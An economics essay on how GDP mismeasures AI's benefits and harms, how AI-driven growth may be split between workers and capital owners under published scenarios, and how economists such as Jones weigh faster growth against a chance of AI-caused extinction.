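In the Taipei Times, Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, makes a bolder claim: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." Turner imagines a wonder drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. Because automated factories running on cheap fusion power would make it at almost no cost, it would add almost nothing to GDP. Something similar has already happened with phones, which became thousands of times more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s while telecoms' share of GDP hardly changed.

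Turner is right about the share but slightly overstates the point about growth. If a drug starts out expensive and gets cheaper, statisticians who treat the cheap version as the same drug will record real growth as more people take it. A drug that costs pennies from the start never gets enough weight to noticeably affect measured growth. In that case, GDP would rise mainly because healthy people can work more, and it would miss nearly all of what makes health valuable.

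Measured output can even fall when people gain. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give the example of a chatbot that accurately tells patients how urgently they need care. If a patient learns that a rash is harmless and skips the appointment, statisticians count one fewer appointment, although the patient is just as healthy and has saved an afternoon. Economists call this "output-saving" technical change. Coyle and Poquiz expect that total output may recover as the freed resources go to other uses.

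Public services have a related problem, because statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. If AI lets a benefits office process the same claims with half the staff, its measured output may fall with its wage bill. If a hospital's diagnoses become more accurate at the same cost, its measured output may not grow.

Free services are even harder to count. According to Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and about 400 million weekly users in May 2025. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter, in which users pay with their attention and data, and value it at what it costs to produce. They add only household use to GDP. When a salesperson uses a chatbot to translate a customer's question, the chatbot is an input to the sale, so adding its value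 separately would count it twice.

Counting free content would have raised measured US growth by 0.09 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2022 and by 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. The later figure covers all free content, including videos and web search, though Nakamura and colleagues think AI probably caused the increase between the two periods. This correction is small compared with the growth rates in dispute, but it leaves out any value to users beyond the cost of production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* tries to measure that value with surveys.

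GDP excludes unpaid housework, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, explains in *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*. People already use AI for this kind of work. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied internet browsing on American home devices from 2021 to 2024. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the habits of those who chose to use it, they predicted who would adopt it from what people had browsed before its release. Adopters spent substantially more time on leisure browsing and about as much as before on productive tasks. A summary from Stanford (2026) reports that AI made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and planning trips. People could be getting more done and enjoying more free time with no change in GDP.

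Even time saved at work may not show up in output. The survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found a correlation of 0.008 between the time workers saved with AI and changes in their output. Workers mostly used the time for leisure on the job or for other tasks. An employee who finishes early and relaxes is better off, although the firm produces no more. But if AI takes over the parts of a job that people enjoy, they may spend more of the day on the parts they don't, and GDP doesn't count that either.

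### Spending that leaves people no better off

Much of what lawyers, marketers and soldiers do is meant to beat somebody else. Turner's example is two law firms that both use AI to search every possible precedent. Each has to keep up with the other, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Turner concludes that such contests raise neither GDP nor human welfare, but their effect on GDP depends on who pays for them.

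If two companies hire lawyers to fight over a contract, the legal work is an intermediate input. The companies' costs offset the law firms' revenue, so the fees don't directly add to GDP. If a divorcing couple hires lawyers, the fees are household consumption and count in full. Government purchases also count, so two countries that buy AI weapons to match each other can both report growth while neither becomes safer. Business spending on long-lasting equipment and software counts too, because statisticians treat it as investment. A trading firm that builds a data centre to react a microsecond before its rivals therefore adds to GDP, even if the rivals soon build their own.

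Defence against fraud works the same way. A bank that subscribes to a deepfake detection service is buying an input, but a family that pays for identity protection is buying a final product. The family may be wise to buy it, but they are paying to get back some of the safety they had for free before the scams. The scams don't lower GDP directly, because money that passes from a victim to a thief is a transfer, not a loss of output.

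Spending on protection usually displaces something else, because buying protection doesn't create the capacity to produce it. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 110. Households spend 3 of the extra 10 on protection from AI scams, and the government spends another 3 on weapons to match a rival's. GDP has grown by 10 percent, but only 4 of the extra 10 is left for things people wanted before the new threats appeared.

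Repairs can also make growth look better than it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can raise GDP through spending on repairs and cleanup. Statisticians don't subtract the value of what wears out (hence "gross" domestic product) or of what a disaster destroys. A family that replaces a laptop after a cyberattack adds the price of the new one to consumption but is no better off than before the attack. An attack that shuts down factories would lower GDP, so the error is greatest for damage that hurts people without interrupting production.

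Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes recording such harms as "intangible liabilities" alongside AI's uncounted benefits. Its examples include cyber risk, lost privacy and the falling value of creative work that AI companies used to train their models. One study it cites found that companies with serious cybersecurity weaknesses had stock returns about 0.33 percent a month lower than more secure firms, so investors seem to notice this risk even though the national accounts don't record it.

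Growth can also look too fast when unpaid work becomes paid. If a family stops looking after a grandparent and rents a care robot instead, the whole rental fee counts as new output. The grandparent was already getting care, so the real gain is the family's extra time, plus or minus any change in the quality of care.

### Telling the errors apart

Measured growth, whether slow or fast, therefore doesn't prove how much good AI has done people. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is so new, and measurement so difficult, that nobody can yet be certain whether it is having an economy-wide effect. An assessor can still learn a good deal by breaking down the total output figure.

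Prices and quantities are a good place to start. If an AI-made product gets much cheaper and people use far more of it, but its share of spending shrinks, its current contribution to growth probably understates what they have gained. Free services and unpaid work need a separate check, since they may have no price. Data on how people spend their time can help, and Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect more of it.

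A useful test for products whose share of spending is growing is whether buyers would still want them if the threat or the rival disappeared. A cancer patient would want a cure whether or not anyone else had one. But a family wouldn't need deepfake protection if there were no deepfakes, and neither parent in a divorce would need an AI-assisted lawyer as badly if the other didn't have one. Spending that fails this test may be necessary, but it isn't evidence that AI has improved people's lives.

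Measuring results directly can then settle many of the doubtful cases. If spending on diagnosis falls while doctors catch more cancers early, growth understates the gain. If spending on fraud protection doubles and people lose as much to fraud as before, the extra spending has at best stopped things from getting worse. Growth can understate some gains and overstate others in the same economy, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

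A forecast also needs a check on which goods its model includes, because there are no prices or results to look at yet. Many growth models contain a single all-purpose good, so spending in them cannot shift from cheap automated products to expensive human ones, or from old products to new ones. If such a model predicts growth of 30 percent a year, the figure describes how much the economy could produce, and statisticians might record a very different number.

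## Working out who receives the growth

Even an accurate growth figure only measures the change in a total. GDP can rise by 8 percent because everyone has 8 percent more, or because a few people have much more and the rest have nothing extra. The labour share, which is workers' part of total income, helps a lot in distinguishing these cases.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to derive both GDP and the labour share for three speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The AI company Anthropic published the paper through its Anthropic Institute. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see AI, though the results hardly make the technology look good. The scenarios are illustrative, and the paper doesn't assign them probabilities.

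### How the model gets from AI to wages

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. People perform each task many times, and AI spreads one performance at a time, so some contracts get an AI review while others don't. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It can't take over the work of builders, drivers, cleaners and everyone else, because the model leaves out advances in robotics.

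The calculation then runs as follows, with figures from the middle scenario:

1. **How much work AI does.** AI can handle 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it in 40 percent of the cases where it could help. It therefore does 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of the work.
2. **How much productivity rises.** The gain on each piece of work is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent. Multiplying by the labour share gives 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45, so TFP rises by about 3 percent. This is the same kind of sum over tasks that Acemoglu used, and it comes out the same whether AI helps workers or replaces them.
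3. **Who gets paid for the work.** A worker who uses AI as a tool still gets paid. If AI replaces the worker, all the pay for that piece of work disappears, even if the saving is tiny. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and software does it for $95. The economy saves $5, but labour loses $100.
4. **What capital earns.** Automation increases demand for chips, data centres and other capital. If suppliers can't add capital quickly, its owners can charge more for it and keep more of the gain.
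5. **Where displaced workers go.** They look for jobs in the other group of occupations, which takes time. Pay in cognitive jobs adjusts slowly, so employers lay people off instead of cutting wages all the way.

The scenarios differ mainly in these settings for 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
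| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

### Splitting the total

Multiplying GDP by the labour share gives total income from work, and the rest goes to capital. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, lists GDP in each scenario at 2025 prices. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) adds the GDP figure for an economy without AI.

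| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of dollars | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Income from work, trillions | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Income from capital, trillions | 13.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 24.4 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

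Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every column. Roughly four fifths of the extra output goes to capital in the modest scenario, nine tenths in the substantial one and all of it in the extreme one. Workers would still be better off than in early 2026, when they received about $18.6 trillion by the same calculation, but they would have made that gain without AI.

The model starts from a conventional labour share of 60 percent. Brown reports that workers' share had already fallen to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Economists measure the share in more than one way, so the change from column to column matters more here than the level.

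Although total pay is flat, some workers gain a lot and others lose. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher, because there is so much more output and AI can't do those jobs. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher despite the flat total, because it covers only people who have jobs, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent.

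How this harm is divided between lower pay and lost jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted freely, they would fall by 42 percent and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent above the no-AI path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. GDP would be about 37 percent higher in the first case and 29 percent higher in the second, so someone who saw only the growth figures would learn little about how wages and unemployment differed.

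Office and professional jobs generally pay more than other work today, so the extreme scenario could narrow the gap between well-paid and badly paid workers, even as it widens the gap between workers and owners.

The model probably understates the harm of losing a job. It assumes that displaced workers who change occupation earn the going wage in the new one immediately, whereas real workers often lose the value of their experience. It also omits recessions and any policy response. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. But the middle scenario is close to what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, and the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and an average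 wage 2.6 percent above it.

### Signs in the labour market so far

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. That could mean AI will have modest effects, or that a much larger change has barely started. All three scenarios begin from the same measurements in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so today's totals can't show which one is under way.

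Figures for early-career workers are more suggestive. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites American evidence of weaker employment growth in recent years among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The model would predict a change in this direction, but Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

### Who owns the capital

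Most people have some stake in capital, through a home or a pension, so capital income doesn't all go to a separate class of people. But ownership is much more concentrated than pay. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the wealthiest 1 percent of US households own 54 percent of publicly traded stocks, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the less wealthy half own 1 percent. It also reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

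In the extreme scenario, capital receives an extra $10.9 trillion a year, of which about $3.3 trillion only replaces the additional equipment that wears out. As a rough estimate, if households received the other $7.6 trillion in proportion to the stocks they own, the top 1 percent would get about $4.1 trillion and the less wealthy half about $76 billion, or roughly $1,100 per household.

That is before tax, and some capital belongs to foreigners or takes other forms, such as housing, which is more widely owned than stocks. But Trammell and Patel doubt that housing would spread the gains much, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. If they are right, the economists' forecast that the richest tenth would hold 80 percent of wealth under rapid progress looks unsurprising.

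### When the mean rises and most people lose

Whether such a change is an improvement depends partly on how much more a dollar counts for someone who has less. Economists call this weighting *inequality aversion* and usually write it as ε. If one person has half the income of another, an extra dollar counts 2^ε times as much for the poorer person. At ε = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, so only the total matters. At ε = 1, it counts twice as much for the poorer person, and at ε = 2, four times as much.

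In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson used this idea to express a whole distribution as a single income. The *equally distributed equivalent* is the income that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For *n* people with incomes *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it equals

[(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

This formula doesn't work when ε is 1, so the geometric mean replaces it. The equivalent equals the ordinary mean if everyone has the same income or if ε is 0. Otherwise it is lower, and it falls further below the mean as incomes become more unequal.

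Suppose a country has 80 workers and 20 owners, and AI more than doubles the owners' incomes while cutting the workers' pay by a fifth:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the 80 workers | $50,000 | $40,000 | −20% |
| Income of each of the 20 owners | $100,000 | $220,000 | +120% |
| Mean income (ε = 0) | $60,000 | $76,000 | +27% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 0.5 | $58,600 | $64,400 | +10% |
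| Equivalent income, ε = 1 | $57,400 | $56,300 | −2% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 2 | $55,600 | $47,800 | −14% |

The change counts as an improvement if ε is below about 0.9 and as a loss if it is higher. Surveys can help in choosing ε. In Clancy's comparison of countries, each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in life satisfaction, which fits a value of 1. But the choice is also a moral judgment about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so people who agree on every fact in the table can still choose different values.

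The measure also doesn't show who gains and who loses, because it depends only on the list of incomes. If a lawyer and an electrician swapped salaries, it wouldn't change, even if the lawyer could no longer pay the mortgage.

### The case that wages will catch up

Economists reasonably respond to the gloomy table of scenarios by arguing that 2030 is too soon to judge. High returns on capital attract investment. As firms add machines, the return falls back to normal, and firms compete for the workers whose skills the machines make more valuable. In standard models, this continues until the whole productivity gain goes to wages.

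Korinek and colleagues accept this argument for the long run, and they tested how much it matters by 2030. In the main scenarios, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. Changing that number in the extreme scenario has large effects:

| Growth in capital per 1 percent rise in its price | 1% | 3% | 6% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21% | +32% | +37% | +43% |
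| Average wage | −9% | +10% | +18% | +30% |
| Labour share | 41% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Total income from work (GDP × labour share) | −17% | 0% | +7% | +17% |

Here, an economy that can build data centres and power stations faster ends up with higher GDP and higher wages than a slower-building economy with the same AI. Knowing why one forecast is higher than another therefore helps predict pay. Workers should do better if the reason is that capital expands more easily, but they may not if the reason is that AI replaces more of them.

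But the reply has limits. The estimates of how capital responds come partly from a model that takes decades to settle, which is most of a career for someone who loses a job in 2029. The average wage can also rise while cognitive workers earn less. And the argument assumes that some tasks will still need people, whose work the extra machines can complement.

### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens if that assumption fails. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a human can.) They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines can perform increasingly demanding tasks over time. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay,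 while investment adds machines, which makes workers relatively scarce and raises their pay.

Wages can rise forever if the hardest tasks stay out of machines' reach for long enough for investment to outpace automation. But if machines eventually do everything, more saving can't keep wages up, because a firm won't pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work.

They simulated four cases:

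- When automation continues at its traditional pace, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end, while growth climbs to the 18 percent often quoted from this model.
- When it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- When AI automates a large batch of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital catches up.

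With the parameters chosen for the simulation, wages after full automation settle at a little over a third of their starting level, while the economy doubles about every four years. Both results come from the same simulation, so anyone who quotes one ought to mention the other.

However, the model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household gets much richer even as its wages collapse. Whether real people would also get richer depends on what they own. Korinek and Suh also find that societies could protect wages by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, or by slowing automation, though slowing it would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

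### The argument over "Capital in the 22nd Century"

In late December 2025, an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a wider dispute about who would receive the growth. It revisits the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital such as a hammer needed a worker to use it. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They argue that robots able to work without people would remove that limit.

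Income would then come almost entirely from capital and become as unequal as ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The highest recorded figure for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after the shift to capital income, partly because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, and only large investors can buy into them. They conclude that a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality.

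Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they skip the likely intermediate outcome. For labour's share to reach zero, either people must have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital must keep earning more than savers demand, however much of it exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes last year's chips obsolete and investors want compensation for that. Capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. Workers would then still benefit from more capital to work with, so a tax that discouraged investment would lower their wages.

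This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily now, but a weaker answer to the worry about inequality. With a labour share of 30 percent, half of today's conventional figure, the owners of capital would collect most of the economy's income.

Other critics questioned the focus on wealth. *Dos Capital*, a round-up of the debate by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the economist Tom Holden's view that inequality in consumption matters instead, which favours taxing consumption. Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies in exchange for a long and comfortable life, and he thinks a very small tax could provide such a life for everybody if people still control the government. He doubts that people would keep that control, or that human property rights would last.

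Trammell returned to the subject in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which explains that labour's *share* of income can fall towards zero while *wages* rise. Italians earn a tiny share of the world's income, but trade with everyone else makes them richer than they would be alone. People could gain from trading with robots in the same way, as long as the robots' advantage is bigger in some tasks than in others. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it rules out such gains by assuming that a machine's advantage over a person is the same in every task it can do. The two predictions about wages therefore differ mainly in what they assume about comparative advantage, and a growth rate doesn't show which assumption is right.

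Labour's share of income might stay high if people want some things because a human makes them, as with a live concert. Once machines have made excellent goods abundant, people might spend most of their money on each other's performances. Trammell finds this possible but unlikely. Spending could go to beachfront land and military equipment instead, and concerts would have to compete for people's time with very good machine-made entertainment.

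### Countries with little capital

Most of these figures are for the United States, which has much of the world's AI industry. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour and could import the equipment to make it productive. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this catching up stops once capital can replace labour, because investors who don't need workers have no reason to seek out low wages. Incomes in different countries would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each had at the start.

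Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. A forecast of faster *world* growth could therefore be right even if the process that has raised incomes in countries such as China ends. Governments in poorer countries would also find it harder to protect people from the effects, since only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, according to Anthropic's framework.

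### Could compensate, and do compensate

Growth does make it easier to help people who lose income. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. The transfer would be roughly $4 trillion a year, about the same share of GDP as Social Security and Medicare combined.

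Economists call this kind of reasoning the *compensation test*, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the test, and counts as an improvement, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay anything, so a change can pass even if it cuts a worker's pay by a fifth and nobody compensates them. If transfers cost nothing, any change that raises total income passes automatically, so passing the test adds almost nothing to the growth forecast.

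The share of growth needed to compensate cognitive workers for their losses is more informative. It would be about 21 percent of the extra GDP in the substantial scenario and 36 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which AI improves and spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, no new tasks are created, and capital is supplied slowly. Compensation then takes 84 percent of the gain. GDP rises by 7.2 percent in that case and 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario, so two forecasts about one point apart can differ fourfold in the share of growth needed to leave those workers no worse off.

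Transfers this large in response to new technology have no precedent, and American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly went without compensation. Trammell and Patel see one reason for hope, which is that taxing the owners of automated firms wouldn't discourage hard work, because machines would do the work. But investors can move capital abroad. If capital earns 5 percent a year and investors put all new investment in the lower-taxed of two countries, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At returns of 100 percent, this takes a year. Workers who have lost their bargaining power may also lack the political influence to demand a transfer.

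Anthropic's framework states that the central challenge is to share the gains from AI widely, not to stimulate growth. It proposes giving Americans investment accounts, funded partly with shares in AI companies. The accounts would take years to grow, so they would have to start early and would do little for someone who loses a job soon.

Many economists seem to agree. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. The signatories think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They see an opportunity for major gains in living standards and a risk of large-scale job losses, and they call on leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

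## Weighing growth against a chance of extinction

Growth scenarios usually assume that everyone survives. In its guide to the 2030 scenarios, Anthropic notes that the model leaves out "possible catastrophic risks", and Korinek and colleagues accept that such risks could be important in any of the three scenarios. The night before the model came out, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote on X that there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people pursues what people want. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked the timing.

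According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and didn't explain how AI would cause human extinction. Axios considers such warnings of extinction impossible to validate. But anyone who uses a growth scenario to decide whether to build AI still needs some estimate of that risk.

The simplest correction is to multiply output by the chance of survival. In the extreme scenario, a 10 percent chance of extinction lowers expected US GDP in 2030 from $44.4 trillion to about $40 trillion, still well above the $33.6 trillion without AI. By this measure, AI looks worthwhile until the risk reaches 24 percent. The calculation is flawed because it counts the death of everyone only as lost output. A better one needs a common scale for consumption and survival.

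### A common scale for consumption and survival

Chad Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, had already proposed such a scale. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. A person who consumes *c* a year gets utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

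Here γ is the risk aversion coefficient, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It plays the same role as inequality aversion in comparisons between people. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes the utility of being alive positive.

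Jones sets ū using the value that economists put on a statistical life, which is about $10 million for an American aged 40 with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption today. This ratio is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption.

In the first model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at rate *g* and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. Starting from consumption of *c*₀, expected welfare is proportional to

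e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) in lost lives and gains g × c × u′(c) in extra consumption. It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens at the level of consumption *c*\* where

v(c\*) = g/δ

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so the gamble gets less attractive the longer it succeeds.

Suppose the AI delivers growth of 10 percent a year with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. Jones describes the risk figures as "completely made up". With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. For v(c) to reach 10, ln c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

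For the same gamble with γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. Society should then run the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, even with γ = 1.

### What infinite growth is worth

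In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it brings a one-time chance of extinction. The *risk cutoff* is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI still gives greater expected welfare than rejecting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Future utility counts for 2 percent less with each year. One percentage point of that discount comes from mortality and the other from impatience, adjusted for births.

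With γ = 2, the cutoffs need only a calculator. Utility in any year is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and could never exceed 7. Added up over the whole future, with consumption growing at rate *g*, it comes to

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This is 325 without AI. The cutoff is 1 minus 325 divided by welfare with AI. Jones reports the cutoffs for 10 percent and infinite growth, and the same formula gives the others:

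| Growth with AI | Total welfare | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 330.0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 335.7 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 15% | 344.1 | 5.6% |
| 30% | 346.9 | 6.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |

The last row also follows from Jones's formula for a "singularity", in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately:

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × 6) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × 0.02/0.02) = 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%

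The first factor is a seventh because people at today's American average already have six sevenths of the highest possible utility. The second is a half because ordinary growth of 2 percent would supply half of the missing seventh anyway, once later years are discounted.

Going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption therefore raises the tolerable extinction risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. The tolerable risk is about three percentage points higher if growth is near Aschenbrenner's 30 percent than if it is near Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent. If γ is 2 and growth is the only benefit, knowing which forecast is right would change the decision only for someone who puts the risk between 3 and 6 percent.

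### When the growth rate matters a great deal

The result depends heavily on γ, as Jones emphasizes. These are the cutoffs in the second model:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A growth forecast is very informative when γ is near 1, because moving from 10 percent to infinite growth raises the cutoff from about a third to over 90 percent. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses a γ above 1.

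Defenders of growth can cite Clancy's life satisfaction data, which fit γ = 1 as well as they fit an inequality aversion of 1. This is real evidence, but satisfaction can't keep rising by half a point per doubling of income on a scale that ends at 10. The average American would reach the top after becoming about a hundred times richer. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure what chance of death people would accept for more money.

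The best estimates may lie in between. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives 1.5 as the realistic value, based on studies of how people respond to risk and to changes in income. Jones doesn't report that case, but the same formula gives a cutoff of about 6 percent for 5 percent growth, 10 percent for 10 percent growth, and 17 percent for infinite consumption. Someone who thinks the risk is 8 percent would then have reason to care whether growth will be 5 percent or 10 percent.

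People would also disagree because their incomes differ. In the γ = 2 case of the first model, a year of life is worth six years' consumption to the average American but only two and a half years' to someone who consumes half as much. The first person should refuse 10 percent growth at a 2 percent annual risk of extinction, and the second should accept it, at least for a while. But the second person would have no reason to accept if the growth went to somebody else.

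The heads of AI companies may have a γ closer to 1. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent while continuing to build AI. Those figures are below the 35 percent cutoff for near-logarithmic utility and well above the γ = 2 cutoff for growth alone. In a 2025 talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. They may also expect AI to cure diseases, or think that a rival will build it if they don't.

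### Longer lives

Halving mortality changes the results far more than any plausible increase in growth. At γ = 2, it raises the highest extinction risk worth accepting for an AI that delivers 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the total chance of dying, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

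The strongest case for accepting a large risk rests on a medical forecast. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be about 26 percent. Raising growth to 10 percent would add three percentage points, and infinite consumption would add one more. Jones expects that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would also find cures, so a high growth forecast may be indirect evidence of better medicine. But halving mortality in this model means that average lifespan rises from 100 years to 200, and a GDP forecast alone doesn't establish that.

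Part of the effect also comes from counting more people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and each additional person adds to total welfare. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a LessWrong post, tries other ways of valuing population. When AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the tolerable risk is 52 percent if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people. It falls to 36 percent if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent under a still more cautious rule.

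Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 10 percent of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the cutoffs.

### A much lower tolerance

Growiec and Prettner use a similar approach and get far smaller numbers. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75 percent a year without AI taking over with one that AI runs, which either kills everyone at once or brings lasting growth of between 5 and 40 percent. With future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, the highest tolerable risks are as follows:

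| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
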